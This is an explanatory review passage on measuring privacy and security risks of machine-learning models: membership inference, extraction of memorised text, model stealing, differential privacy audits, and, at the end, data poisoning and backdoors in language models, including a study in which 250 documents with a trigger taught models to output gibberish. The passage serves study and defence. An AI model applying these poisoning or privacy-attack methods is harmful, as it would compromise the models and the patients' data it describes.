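An attack can have higher balanced accuracy than another but find fewer members at a low false positive rate. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues measured balanced accuracy of 59.4% for the loss attack and 53.5% for an older attack that guesses only about unusual images. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the loss attack found essentially no members, the older attack found 2.2% of them, and LiRA found 8.4%. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. It has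 a similar weakness because it includes performance at false positive rates too high to be useful in practice. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommended reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, and many later evaluations do.

### Testing the most vulnerable records

In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) argue that the newer measure is still an average, because it counts how many members an attack finds across a whole dataset, while a patient wants to know whether it finds her. They illustrate this with a "defence" that publishes only whether one particular person is in the data, which completely exposes that person and nobody else. In a test on 50,000 records, the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most 1 in 50,000, so the defence looks nearly perfect, and adding more records makes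 it look even better.

Ordinary models have a milder form of this problem. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 CIFAR-10 models, each trained on a random half of the images, to measure each image's risk separately. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified about 4% of members overall, but it succeeded 99.9% of the time for the most vulnerable image. The most exposed images tended to be mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as a boat on land.

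Few testers can train 20,000 models. Aerni and colleagues therefore proposed planting 500 "canaries", records designed to be about as vulnerable as the most vulnerable real record, and measuring the attack's success on those alone. This method takes 64 models. The right canary depends on the defence. Mislabelled images work for most defences, but wrong labels have no effect on a method that learns from unlabelled images, so for that method they used a different kind of picture.

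They then re-tested five defences that come without a mathematical guarantee, adapting the attack where the design called for it:

- HAMP hides the model's confidence and preserves only the order of its predictions. The adapted attack ignores confidence and counts how often the model correctly labels 18 shifted or flipped copies of the image.
- Self-supervised learning does most of its training without labels. The adapted attack looks inside the model and checks whether it represents two altered copies of an image unusually similarly. They tried two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.
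- SELENA trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, and a final model learns about each record only from models that never saw it. A mislabelled image can still leak through a near-identical neighbour, so the canaries were mislabelled images with duplicates.
- RelaxLoss stops the training loss from falling too low, and data-free distillation trains the final model only on synthetic images. Ordinary LiRA was enough for both once the canaries were in place.

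| Defence | Accuracy on test images | Members found, ordinary test | Canaries found, adapted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100% |
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
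| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

All attack figures are at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The undefended 13.4% is not comparable with the earlier 4%, because these models trained on about twice the 20,000 images used above. Data-free distillation looked the safest of the five on the ordinary test but was nearly the worst on the adapted one. Some earlier researchers had argued that it was private because the synthetic images don't look like the originals.

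DP-SGD, the standard way to train with differential privacy, did much better. Papers proposing other defences had usually compared them with DP-SGD at strict settings and poor accuracy. Aerni and colleagues instead tuned it for accuracy, adding so little noise that the formal guarantee became meaningless. It still leaked far less than the other defences at similar accuracy, but this advantage disappeared when they raised accuracy to nearly 92%.

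The finding that the five defences fail is solid, because one successful attack is enough to show it. The ranking of DP-SGD above them is less certain. Aerni and colleagues used ordinary LiRA against DP-SGD because they knew of no adapted attack that beats it when the attacker sees only the finished model. A better attack might raise the 9.5%. They also tested only one dataset. Their mislabelled canaries resemble errors that are likely to occur in real data, such as wrong diagnosis codes in a hospital's records.

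### Do these attacks work on well-trained models?

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and two colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests made LiRA look too strong because the target models were often far too confident about their training data. On CIFAR-10, the usual test model's average loss was 71 times higher on new images than on training images. Standard measures against overfitting cut that ratio to 1.88 with no loss of accuracy, and LiRA's true positive rate at 0.1% false positives fell from 10.3% to 2.7%. Starting from a pretrained model cut the true positive rate to 0.5%.

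Earlier testers had also set the attack's threshold using the target's own training data, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Jebreel and Sánchez set it using only shadow models and aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001%, but the actual rate on the better-trained CIFAR-10 models averaged 0.033% and varied widely. About 91% of the attacker's claims of membership were correct if 10% of candidates were members, compared with about 67% if 1% were members.

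These results seem to conflict with those of Aerni and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. Jebreel and Sánchez report how many members an attacker finds across a dataset, and that average can be low even if a few people are almost fully exposed. They describe their figures as a conservative upper bound on what a strong attacker could achieve, but an attack can only establish a lower bound. Their results are much more reassuring for a hospital worried about mass identification than for a patient with a very unusual record.

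The records LiRA flagged at very low false positive rates changed a lot from one training run to the next. A hospital therefore can't reliably run the attack once to find its vulnerable patients and remove their records. The ranking of records by likelihood ratio was more stable, although the very top of the list still shifted.

### How the best attack changes along the pipeline

If the choice of attack matters this much, a tester needs to know which one to use. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared attacks on image classifiers in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, changing one part of the training pipeline at a time. They separate two threat models. In audit mode, the tester knows which records were in the training data and uses this to choose the best threshold. In attack mode, the attacker has to estimate the threshold from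 shadow models and other data. A hospital checking its own model can use audit mode, but the measured attack success may be higher than an outsider could achieve with the same method.

The success of a membership inference attack can be measured with three metrics. Balanced accuracy suits cases where both kinds of mistake are about equally harmful. The true positive rate at a low false positive rate suits cases where wrongly identifying an example as training data does serious harm. The true negative rate at a low false negative rate is the share of non-members an attack can rule out while missing almost no members. A copyright owner screening a large archive for works that a company may have used would care most about this last metric, because she can check the remaining candidates by hand.

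Four of the attacks are enough to show how the ranking changes. LiRA is described above. RMIA compares a record's likelihood ratio with those of other records. The modified-entropy attack reduces the model's prediction to one number and sets a threshold for each class. The quantile attack learns what score to expect from each kind of non-member. The table gives their balanced accuracy in audit mode on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. Random guessing would score 50%.

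| Target model | LiRA | RMIA | Modified entropy | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.2% | 75.3% | 82.0% | 80.5% |
| 10% of training labels wrong | 78.9% | 80.8% | 87.5% | 77.6% |
| Different architecture (Swin-T) | 64.1% | 62.4% | 67.9% | 65.2% |
| DP-SGD | 52.0% | 66.7% | 70.3% | 69.9% |
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned | 59.9% | 65.9% | 58.2% | 72.6% |

The last row matters most to a hospital that fine-tunes a supplier's model. If the hospital relied on the modified-entropy attack, the best in every other row, it would measure 58% and might conclude that little had leaked, but the quantile attack reaches 73% on the same model.

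The ranking of attacks also depends on the metric. On CIFAR-10, the modified-entropy attack had the best balanced accuracy, at 66%, but found only 0.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. LiRA had a lower balanced accuracy but found 1.4%. Moving from audit to attack mode lowered the modified-entropy attack's accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-100 and 7 on a set of larger photographs. Chen and colleagues recommend the quantile attack for attack mode because its accuracy usually barely changed, but on the larger photographs it dropped from 57% to 51%, close to guessing, while RMIA stayed at 60%.

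The choice of attack can even affect which privacy method appears to work better. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen records from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Chen and colleagues compared two unlearning methods by how closely their outputs resembled a properly retrained model, and which method came closer depended on the attack used to measure the resemblance.

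The set-up probably understates how well LiRA works. Chen and colleagues trained 5 shadow models, while Carlini and colleagues trained 256 in the original study. On CIFAR-100, at a 0.1% false positive rate, Chen's version found 2.5% of members and the original found 27.6%. Chen's standard model was also heavily overfitted, with 99.98% accuracy on training images and 62% on new ones. The rankings are therefore most useful to testers who can train only a few shadow models, and the absolute numbers would not transfer to a carefully trained model.

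### Why language models are harder to test

LiRA needs many copies of the target, but a company typically trains a large language model once, at great expense. It is also unclear what counts as a member, because a document may be missing from the training data while a quotation from it, an edited version or a near-copy is present.

A third problem has spoiled many published tests. Outsiders seldom know exactly what a model trained on, so they often treat documents from before its data cutoff as members and later ones as non-members. The two groups then differ in topic and style as well as membership. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which Das and colleagues beat the best reported attacks on several such test sets with classifiers that did not use the model.

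In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 language models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They ran the LiRA membership inference attack on them, with members and non-members drawn at random from the same data. When the models saw each text once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Repetition raised the risk, with the AUC rising from 0.573 to 0.797 when a model with 140 million parameters went through its data ten times.

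Banaei and colleagues ran the cleanest test so far on an established training recipe. They used OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which has published the training data and the order in which the model saw them. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, chose one document from each pair at random, and repeated the model's last 50-billion-token pretraining stage with the chosen documents inserted. The institute's own run, without those documents, served as the control. The researchers also removed candidate documents that had overlaps of 40 words or more with the original training data, though paraphrases could have slipped through.

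For documents the model saw once, the best simple attack compared the probabilities that the model and a comparison model gave to the text. It had an AUC of 0.767 but caught only 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. If 0.2% of the candidates were members, more than 99% of its accusations would be wrong. No real attacker would have such a perfect comparison model. Attacks without any comparison model caught at most 1.6% of members.

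The average also obscures large differences between kinds of text. With a separate threshold for each source, the attack detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and 5.5% of scientific papers. Banaei and colleagues conclude that detection can work for short, formulaic documents. Many clinical notes fit that description, so the 3.8% figure should give a hospital little reassurance.

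Repeated documents were far easier to detect. For scientific papers, the share detected at a 1% false positive rate rose from 6% after one exposure to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight, although the later figures come from only about 100 pairs each. Further training partly erased a document's effect on the model. Documents inserted early kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the stage, while those inserted late kept 82% of a much smaller peak. Post-training, which turned the model into an assistant, left 89% of the average effect in place, so a company can't rely on that step to remove the evidence.

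It is much easier to detect that a model trained on a collection. With 13 matched pairs, a statistical test had an 80% chance of detecting the training at the usual 5% significance level. It needed 87 pairs when the comparison model was a weaker one, the public checkpoint from before the final stage. A hospital that suspected a company of using its notes might be able to prove it this way, but it would need similar notes that the company certainly never had. Without them, the hospital could wrongly conclude that the company had used its notes. Scientific papers that the model had never seen also became more probable because it had trained on similar ones, and that shift was nearly twice the effect of membership itself.

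### Extracting memorised text

In the usual test for data extraction, the tester gives the model the opening of a training document and checks whether it produces the rest. Because language models choose their words partly at random, one failed attempt doesn't settle much. If a single attempt reproduces the text with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>,

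and the tester can report how many attempts an attacker would need to reach, say, a 90% chance.

Hayes and colleagues applied this measure to the 1,000 texts that LiRA had most confidently labelled as members, of which 713 were. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and looked for the next 50. Even the easiest member to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success (a *q* of about 1 in 100,000). A text can therefore be detectable as a member but very hard to recover, so the two risks need separate tests.

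*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports tests of whether four commercial models would reproduce famous books. The researchers supplied a short opening, such as a book's first sentence, and asked for an exact continuation. They scored the output by near-verbatim recall, the proportion of the book that appeared in long, almost exact blocks. The highest score was 95.8%, for one book reproduced by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model. Most experiments recovered 10% or less of a book. The paper makes no claim about which company's model is riskier overall.

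Repetition is a likely reason for the contrast. Copies and quotations of a popular book may appear many times in the training data, while the small models in the other study were trained on each text only once. Most patient records are not widely quoted, but medical notes often contain passages copied from one visit to the next, which might make them easier to extract.

A model that reproduces most of a novel has clearly memorised it. Short medical text is harder to judge, because a model may complete a standard discharge note correctly after learning the usual wording from other notes. To check for memorisation, a hospital would need to run the same prompts on a model that was not trained on that patient's records. Extraction tests therefore need a comparison group when the text is short or predictable, as membership tests do.

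### Measuring model stealing

In a model extraction attack, the attacker trains a substitute on the target model's answers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines fidelity as how closely the substitute matches the target. For a classifier, a simple measure of fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the two models give the same answer. Fidelity differs from accuracy, because two models that each classify 90% of patients correctly might agree on only 80% of them if they make their mistakes on different patients.

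The other measure is the effort the attack takes, usually counted in queries. Fidelity means little without it, because 95% agreement after a thousand queries is much more serious than the same agreement after ten million. Fidelity also depends on the test inputs. A substitute may match the hospital's model on routine scans but differ on rare ones, so testing only typical cases can overstate how closely the copy matches.

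Stealing a model also affects the privacy of the records. Zhao and colleagues note that attackers can use extracted models to infer sensitive data. The hospital can limit queries to its own model, but not to a copy on an attacker's computer.

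## Differential privacy and the auditing of its guarantees

A hospital that attacks its own model learns only a lower bound on the leakage. Differential privacy provides an upper bound. It is a property of the training procedure, so the hospital has to build it in before training and can't confirm it by inspecting the finished model's weights.

### What the definition promises one patient

Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the records, so the same data can produce many different models. Let *M* be the training procedure, *D* the hospital's dataset and *D*′ the same dataset without one patient's record. *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

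Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*,

and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ swapped. The set *S* could be all the models that complete the patient's name with her diagnosis. Leaving *δ* aside, her record can make such a model at most 1.11 times as likely if *ε* is 0.1, and at most 2.7 times as likely if *ε* is 1.

The *δ* term allows for rare failures and must be very small. Near and Darais (2023) point out in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* that a procedure could publish one randomly chosen person's data in full and still satisfy the definition if *δ* exceeds 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of people. With 50,000 patients, even the common choice of *δ* = 0.00001 would let a procedure do this half the time.

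The guarantee holds no matter what else the attacker knows or how many queries she sends to the finished model. When the hospital trains several models on the same records, the combined *ε* is at most the sum of their individual values. For two models with *ε* of 1 and 2, it is at most 3.

Differential privacy doesn't prevent people from drawing conclusions about a patient. If the model learns from other patients that a drug often damages the kidneys, an insurer who knows she takes that drug can infer her risk. The insurer could have inferred it even if she had never visited the hospital, so the inference doesn't count as a leak of her record under differential privacy.

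### How DP-SGD trains a model

DP-SGD changes the ordinary training loop so that no single record can have much influence on it. Each step goes as follows:

1. The program builds a batch by including each record independently with probability *q*.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch. Ordinary training needs only the average.
3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length *C*. If *C* is 1, a gradient of length 12 from a mislabelled scan shrinks to length 1, and a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is.
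4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation *σC* to every coordinate.
5. It divides the result by the expected batch size and updates the weights.

Clipping limits one record's effect on the sum to *C*, and the noise hides changes of that size. Sampling batches at random adds protection, because an attacker can't be sure the record was in any particular batch.

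A privacy accountant, which is a program or formula, then works out the total *ε* over all steps. Many accountants use Rényi differential privacy, which limits a kind of average of the probability ratio in the definition. A number called the order, *α*, sets how much weight the average gives to extreme cases. At order 2, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, give the cost of *T* steps as

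*ρ* = *T* log(1 + *q*²(*e*<sup>1/*σ*²</sup> − 1)),

and the standard conversion is *ε* = *ρ* + ln(1/*δ*)/(*α* − 1). Suppose the hospital runs 10,000 steps with *q* = 0.01, *σ* = 1 and *δ* = 0.00001. Then *ρ* is about 1.7 and *ε* is about 13.2. The corresponding calculation at order 4 gives about 7.5 for exactly the same training run. Both are valid upper bounds, so the accountant tries many orders and reports the smallest result.

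The privacy proof for DP-SGD assumes that the program samples its batches at random. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) notes that many developers instead shuffle the records and cut them into fixed-size batches, which often works better in practice, but still report the *ε* for random sampling. The proof doesn't formally cover shuffling.

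### What epsilon means for an attacker

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let *S* be the set of models for which the attacker would say "she was in the data". If the hospital trained on the patient's record, the probability of landing in *S* is the attack's true positive rate (TPR). If it didn't, the probability is the false positive rate (FPR). Substituting these into the definition gives

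TPR ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> × FPR + *δ*.

The table applies this to an attacker with a false positive rate of 0.1%, with *δ* small enough to ignore.

| *ε* | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 8 | No limit from this formula (it gives 298%) |

Applying the definition to the models outside *S* gives a second limit, which is 99.97% at *ε* = 8, too weak to reassure a patient. At small *ε*, though, the limit is a much stronger guarantee than a good score on an attack test, because it applies to every record separately, including the most unusual one.

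Near and Darais report a consensus that an *ε* of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, but many organisations have used values between 1 and 20 because strict settings reduce accuracy. Modi and colleagues cite 2022 results on the CIFAR-10 photographs, where the best private model reached about 60% accuracy at *ε* = 1 and needed an *ε* of about 8 to pass 80%, while models trained without differential privacy exceed 99%.

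When *ε* is large, the proof no longer rules out leakage, but the model doesn't necessarily leak. In tests by Aerni and colleagues, for example, DP-SGD resisted attacks fairly well even with a meaningless formal guarantee.

### Turning an attack into a lower bound

Auditing runs the same calculation in reverse. If an attack achieves certain rates, then

*ε* ≥ ln((TPR − *δ*)/FPR).

An attack that identifies 20% of members at a false positive rate of 1% shows that *ε* is at least ln 20, or about 3. A developer's claim that *ε* is 1 would therefore be false.

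In practice the auditor plants a canary, trains many models with it and many without it, and counts how often the attack is right. The counts are only samples, so she has to allow for luck. Suppose she trains 1,000 models without the canary and the attack never wrongly claims to see it. The true false positive rate might still be above zero. If it were *p*, the chance of no false positives would be (1 − *p*)<sup>1,000</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. At 95% confidence she can therefore say only that the rate is below 0.3%. Even if the attack catches the canary every time it is present, the bound is

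*ε* ≥ ln(1/0.003) ≈ 5.8.

A program that published all its training data would get the same 5.8. To prove that *ε* is at least 8, the auditor would need a perfect attack and about 9,000 models trained without the canary. An audited value of 5 may therefore depend more on how many models the auditor trained than on how much the program leaks.

### Auditing with a single training run

Nobody trains a large model thousands of times just to audit it. Steinke and colleagues found a way to do it with one run, by planting many canaries at once:

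1. The auditor prepares *m* canaries and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data.
2. She trains the model once.
3. She scores each canary, for example by how low the model's loss on it is.
4. She guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were in the data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and makes no guess about the rest.

If *δ* is zero, differential privacy limits the chance of guessing any one coin toss correctly to *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>/(*e*<sup>*ε*</sup> + 1), which is 73% for *ε* = 1. Steinke and colleagues proved that *m* independent coin tosses in one run are nearly as informative as *m* separate runs. If the auditor gets 90 of 100 guesses right, that accuracy corresponds to an *ε* of 2.2, and the lower bound after allowing for chance is about 1.6. Sample size still caps the lower bound, since 1,000 correct guesses out of 1,000 again give 5.8, but the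 auditor can now raise the cap by adding canaries instead of training more models.

Steinke and colleagues audited a CIFAR-10 model that had been proved to have an *ε* of at most 4, and found that *ε* was at least 1.8. The auditor could see every intermediate version of the model and insert canaries with any gradient. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy by less than 5%. Steinke and colleagues tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, so the stated 95% confidence is somewhat too high.

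Better attacks have since narrowed the gap. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) reports lower bounds up to three times higher in some cases. But part of the gap can't be closed this way, as Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, proved. They illustrate the limits with three procedures that have no privacy at all (*ε* is infinite) and that a one-run audit can still miss:

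- One procedure publishes a single randomly chosen record. It completely exposes that person, but the auditor learns nothing about nearly all of her canaries.
- Another publishes the whole dataset with a small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. A single run will probably show nothing.
- A third publishes only whether the number of patients with some condition is odd or even. Someone who knows everyone else's status can work out the last patient's, but the auditor is guessing about all the canaries at once and does no better than chance.

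Keinan and colleagues found that the problem in the odd-or-even example, which they call interference, is especially important for DP-SGD because every update mixes many records. Differential privacy protects a patient even from an attacker who knows all the other records, but a one-run auditor knows much less than such an attacker.

### How close audits come to the proof

How close audits of DP-SGD come to the proved *ε* depends largely on what the auditor can do. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) describes an earlier test in which the audit's lower bound nearly matched the proved *ε*, but the training set contained either one record or none. Modi and colleagues describe later audits with lower bounds within about 30% of the proved value. Some of these assume an auditor who controls gradients directly, and others one who sees only the final model and plants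 an ordinary image. The second kind of auditor is much closer to the threat a hospital would face after publishing its model's weights.

Modi and colleagues explain that the audits behind those near-matches use whichever threshold looks best on the same data used to measure success, and extrapolate from a curve that the results may not follow. Both practices can inflate the estimate, so the published figures aren't strictly lower bounds. Audits that need less compute do less well. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), the best efficient method is tight for simple procedures, such as adding noise to a single count, but loose for DP-SGD, and it may need millions of planted records.

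Modi and colleagues also showed how much an audit depends on its canaries. They added a filter to DP-SGD that regularly drops the records that are most unusual for the current model, such as those with the largest gradients. The proved *ε* stays the same, because two datasets that differ by one record still differ by at most one after the filter removes the *k* most unusual records from each. The audited *ε* fell to roughly zero in a wide range of tests, with little loss of accuracy. Either filtered training is far more private than the proof guarantees, or current audits miss some leakage. The second explanation seems quite possible, since most canaries are deliberately the kind of unusual record the filter removes, although Modi and colleagues also tried canaries designed to evade it. A hospital might also dislike the filter because the records it drops could belong to patients with rare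 diseases.

*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) describes work by Hu and colleagues, who found that models with the same proved guarantee could leak very different amounts in practice, depending on training settings such as the batch size or learning rate.

### When the program doesn't match the proof

If an audit's lower bound on privacy loss exceeds the proved upper bound, either the proof or the program is wrong. Tramèr and colleagues used this test in 2022 to show that an open-source program for private training didn't meet its stated guarantee. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) applies the same test to the public code of four published methods, DPSGD-HF, DPSUR, DP-FETA and PrivImage. Their guarantees rest on an analysis of one version of the noisy step, but their code runs other versions. The paper proposes a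 corrected analysis. It audits a single step on very small datasets, which makes the greatest possible leakage easier to detect.

Audits can also miss serious failures, including weak randomness. The noise in DP-SGD protects patients only if nobody can predict it. Computers usually generate noise from a starting number, the seed, and anyone who learns the seed can recreate the noise and subtract it. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, examined how popular libraries do this:

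- Opacus, the main library for PyTorch, uses an insecure generator by default. It has a secure mode, but that mode needs a package that nobody has updated since 2021 and that doesn't work out of the box with current versions.
- TensorFlow Privacy and JAX Privacy offer no cryptographically secure generator.
- TensorFlow Federated, which trains across several participants, takes its seed from the server's clock and increases it by a fixed amount each round. A participant who knows the start time to within ten seconds has about ten million seeds to try, which an ordinary computer can do offline.

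Prabhu and colleagues showed that auditing tools don't detect this. The noise still has the right statistical pattern, and the auditor doesn't try to guess the seed during the attack.

Rounding causes a different problem. The proofs assume noise with infinitely many decimal places, but computers store rounded numbers, and some rounded results are possible only for certain original values. In *Are We There Yet?*, Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021) exploited this to attack the usual way of generating bell-curve noise, and also exploited the time that noise generation takes. Near and Darais advise developers to use well-tested libraries instead of writing their own. That is good advice for rounding errors, but a hospital that used such a library with its default settings could still generate predictable noise.

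### What a stated epsilon leaves out

NIST published the final version of the guidelines by Near and Darais in March 2025 as Special Publication 800-226. The draft arranges the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid with *ε* at the top, where the protection at each level depends on the levels below.

The unit of privacy comes just below *ε* and specifies whose or what data the two datasets in the definition differ by. Near and Darais consider it in many ways more important than *ε*. Suppose the hospital trains on clinical notes and reports an *ε* of 2 for each note. By simple addition, a patient with 30 notes gets an *ε* of 60, which offers practically no protection. To protect all of a patient's notes together, the hospital could limit how many each patient contributes, but it would need more noise to achieve the same *ε* per patient.

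Reports of *ε* also have to include *δ*. Near and Darais give an example in which the same guarantee can be reported as *ε* = 1.45 with *δ* = 0.01, or as *ε* = 4.39 with *δ* = 10<sup>−20</sup>. A vendor could choose the first to make the guarantee look stronger.

The lower layers of the pyramid concern problems that no training algorithm can fix. DP-SGD normally assumes that whoever runs the training can be trusted, because they see the raw records and gradients. Its guarantee also doesn't cover anything else the hospital publishes from the same data, such as exact tables of rare diagnoses.

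### VaultGemma, a language model with a guarantee

In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model trained entirely with differential privacy. Applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning protects the fine-tuning data but doesn't remove anything the model memorised earlier.

*VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of *ε* ≤ 2.0 and *δ* ≤ 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. Training ran for 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. Large batches help because the noise added to the sum of the gradients doesn't grow with the batch, so averaging over more records leaves less noise in the result.

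The unit of privacy is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document. A long document can span several sequences, and the team sampled some documents up to seven times. Each copy counts separately, so for a short document that appears seven times, adding the *ε* of 2 for each copy gives 14, with a larger *δ*. Someone whose phone number appears on hundreds of web pages gets no meaningful guarantee. The team also used JAX Privacy, so the protection depends on the seed being unpredictable and staying secret.

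The cost in utility was large. The figures are percentage scores on standard tests.

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (1 billion, no privacy) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion, no privacy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the VaultGemma team describes its model as comparable to models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier. Private training may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, since VaultGemma used the data and training recipe of the older Gemma 2.

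The team also gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no memorised text in this model, but found some in every ordinary Gemma model. This is encouraging evidence of resistance to common kinds of extraction, even for text the sequence-level guarantee covers poorly, but a membership test might still detect that some of that text was in the training data.

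Differential privacy may lead a model to make more unsupported claims, the drawback that matters most to a hospital, and test scores may not show this. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J, an older open model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They then had it write articles on some of the same topics, choosing ones in AI that were too recent for the original model to know. When the model was fine-tuned without differential privacy, the source article supported 37.7% of its claims. This fell to 33.8% at *ε* = 16 and 31.6% at *ε* = 8, compared with 32.9% for the model before any fine-tuning, so training at *ε* = 8 had taught it nothing measurable about these topics. The drop at *ε* = 16 wasn't statistically significant on its own, but human raters also found more unsupported claims from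 the private model.

The private models generated false statements in place of what they hadn't learned, and often repeated the same ones. The private models frequently scored better than the ordinary model on perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, so a hospital that checked only perplexity would miss the problem.

In further tests by Ramesh and colleagues, a fact had to appear several times in the training data before a model trained with differential privacy learned it. Differential privacy is meant to keep a model from learning a patient's personal details, but it would also keep the model from learning about a rare side effect that appears in only one or two patients' notes, which a doctor would want the model to know about.

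## Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors

Differential privacy also limits what an attacker can do with one poisoned record, but the limit weakens quickly as the attacker adds more. At an *ε* of 1, ignoring *δ*, one record can make a given result up to 2.7 times as likely, and ten records can make it up to *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, times as likely. Research on poisoning therefore relies mostly on other measurements and defences.

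### Kinds of poisoning and who could carry them out

Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers only for chosen inputs, such as one patient's scan. A backdoor changes the answer for any input that contains a trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of a scan. Targeted poisoning and backdoors are harder to notice than general damage because the model still does well on ordinary test data.

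The possible attackers differ from stage to stage:

- During pretraining, anyone who can publish on the web might insert poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset.
- During fine-tuning, the attacker could be a contractor who writes examples, or someone who can get false entries into a hospital's records.
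- When developers train a model on human preferences, a dishonest rater could reward bad answers whenever the trigger appears.
- In federated learning, a participating hospital could send corrupt updates, which secure aggregation would hide.
- If a hospital outsources training or downloads a finished model, whoever ran the training had control of everything, including the weights.

### Measuring success and counting poison

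The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. It means little without accuracy on clean data, because a model that always gave the attacker's answer would score 100%. Souly and colleagues also report near-trigger accuracy, or how often the model behaves normally when the input contains a string that merely resembles the trigger.

Papers usually report the attacker's budget as a number of records or as a poisoning rate, the share of the training data the attacker controls. The rate can be ambiguous because it may refer to only part of the training data. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 2% of refusal examples gave an attack success rate above 90%. The fine-tuning set of 24,500 examples included 4,500 refusal examples, so the attack used 90 records, or about 0.4% of the full set.

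Whether large models are harder to poison can depend on whether an attack needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. If an attack needs 0.1% of the data, the attacker has to insert 260 million poisoned tokens to poison a model trained on 260 billion, and the task gets harder as datasets grow. If it needs a fixed number of documents, a larger dataset doesn't make the attack harder, and may make it easier because there are more places to insert them.

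### The 250-document study

Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this directly in October 2025. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more data, about 20 tokens per parameter, though some runs used half or double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. Each document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

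They measured success by the rise in perplexity after the trigger, counting a rise of more than 50 as noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so reducing the poisoning rate by a factor of more than 20 had little effect on the result.

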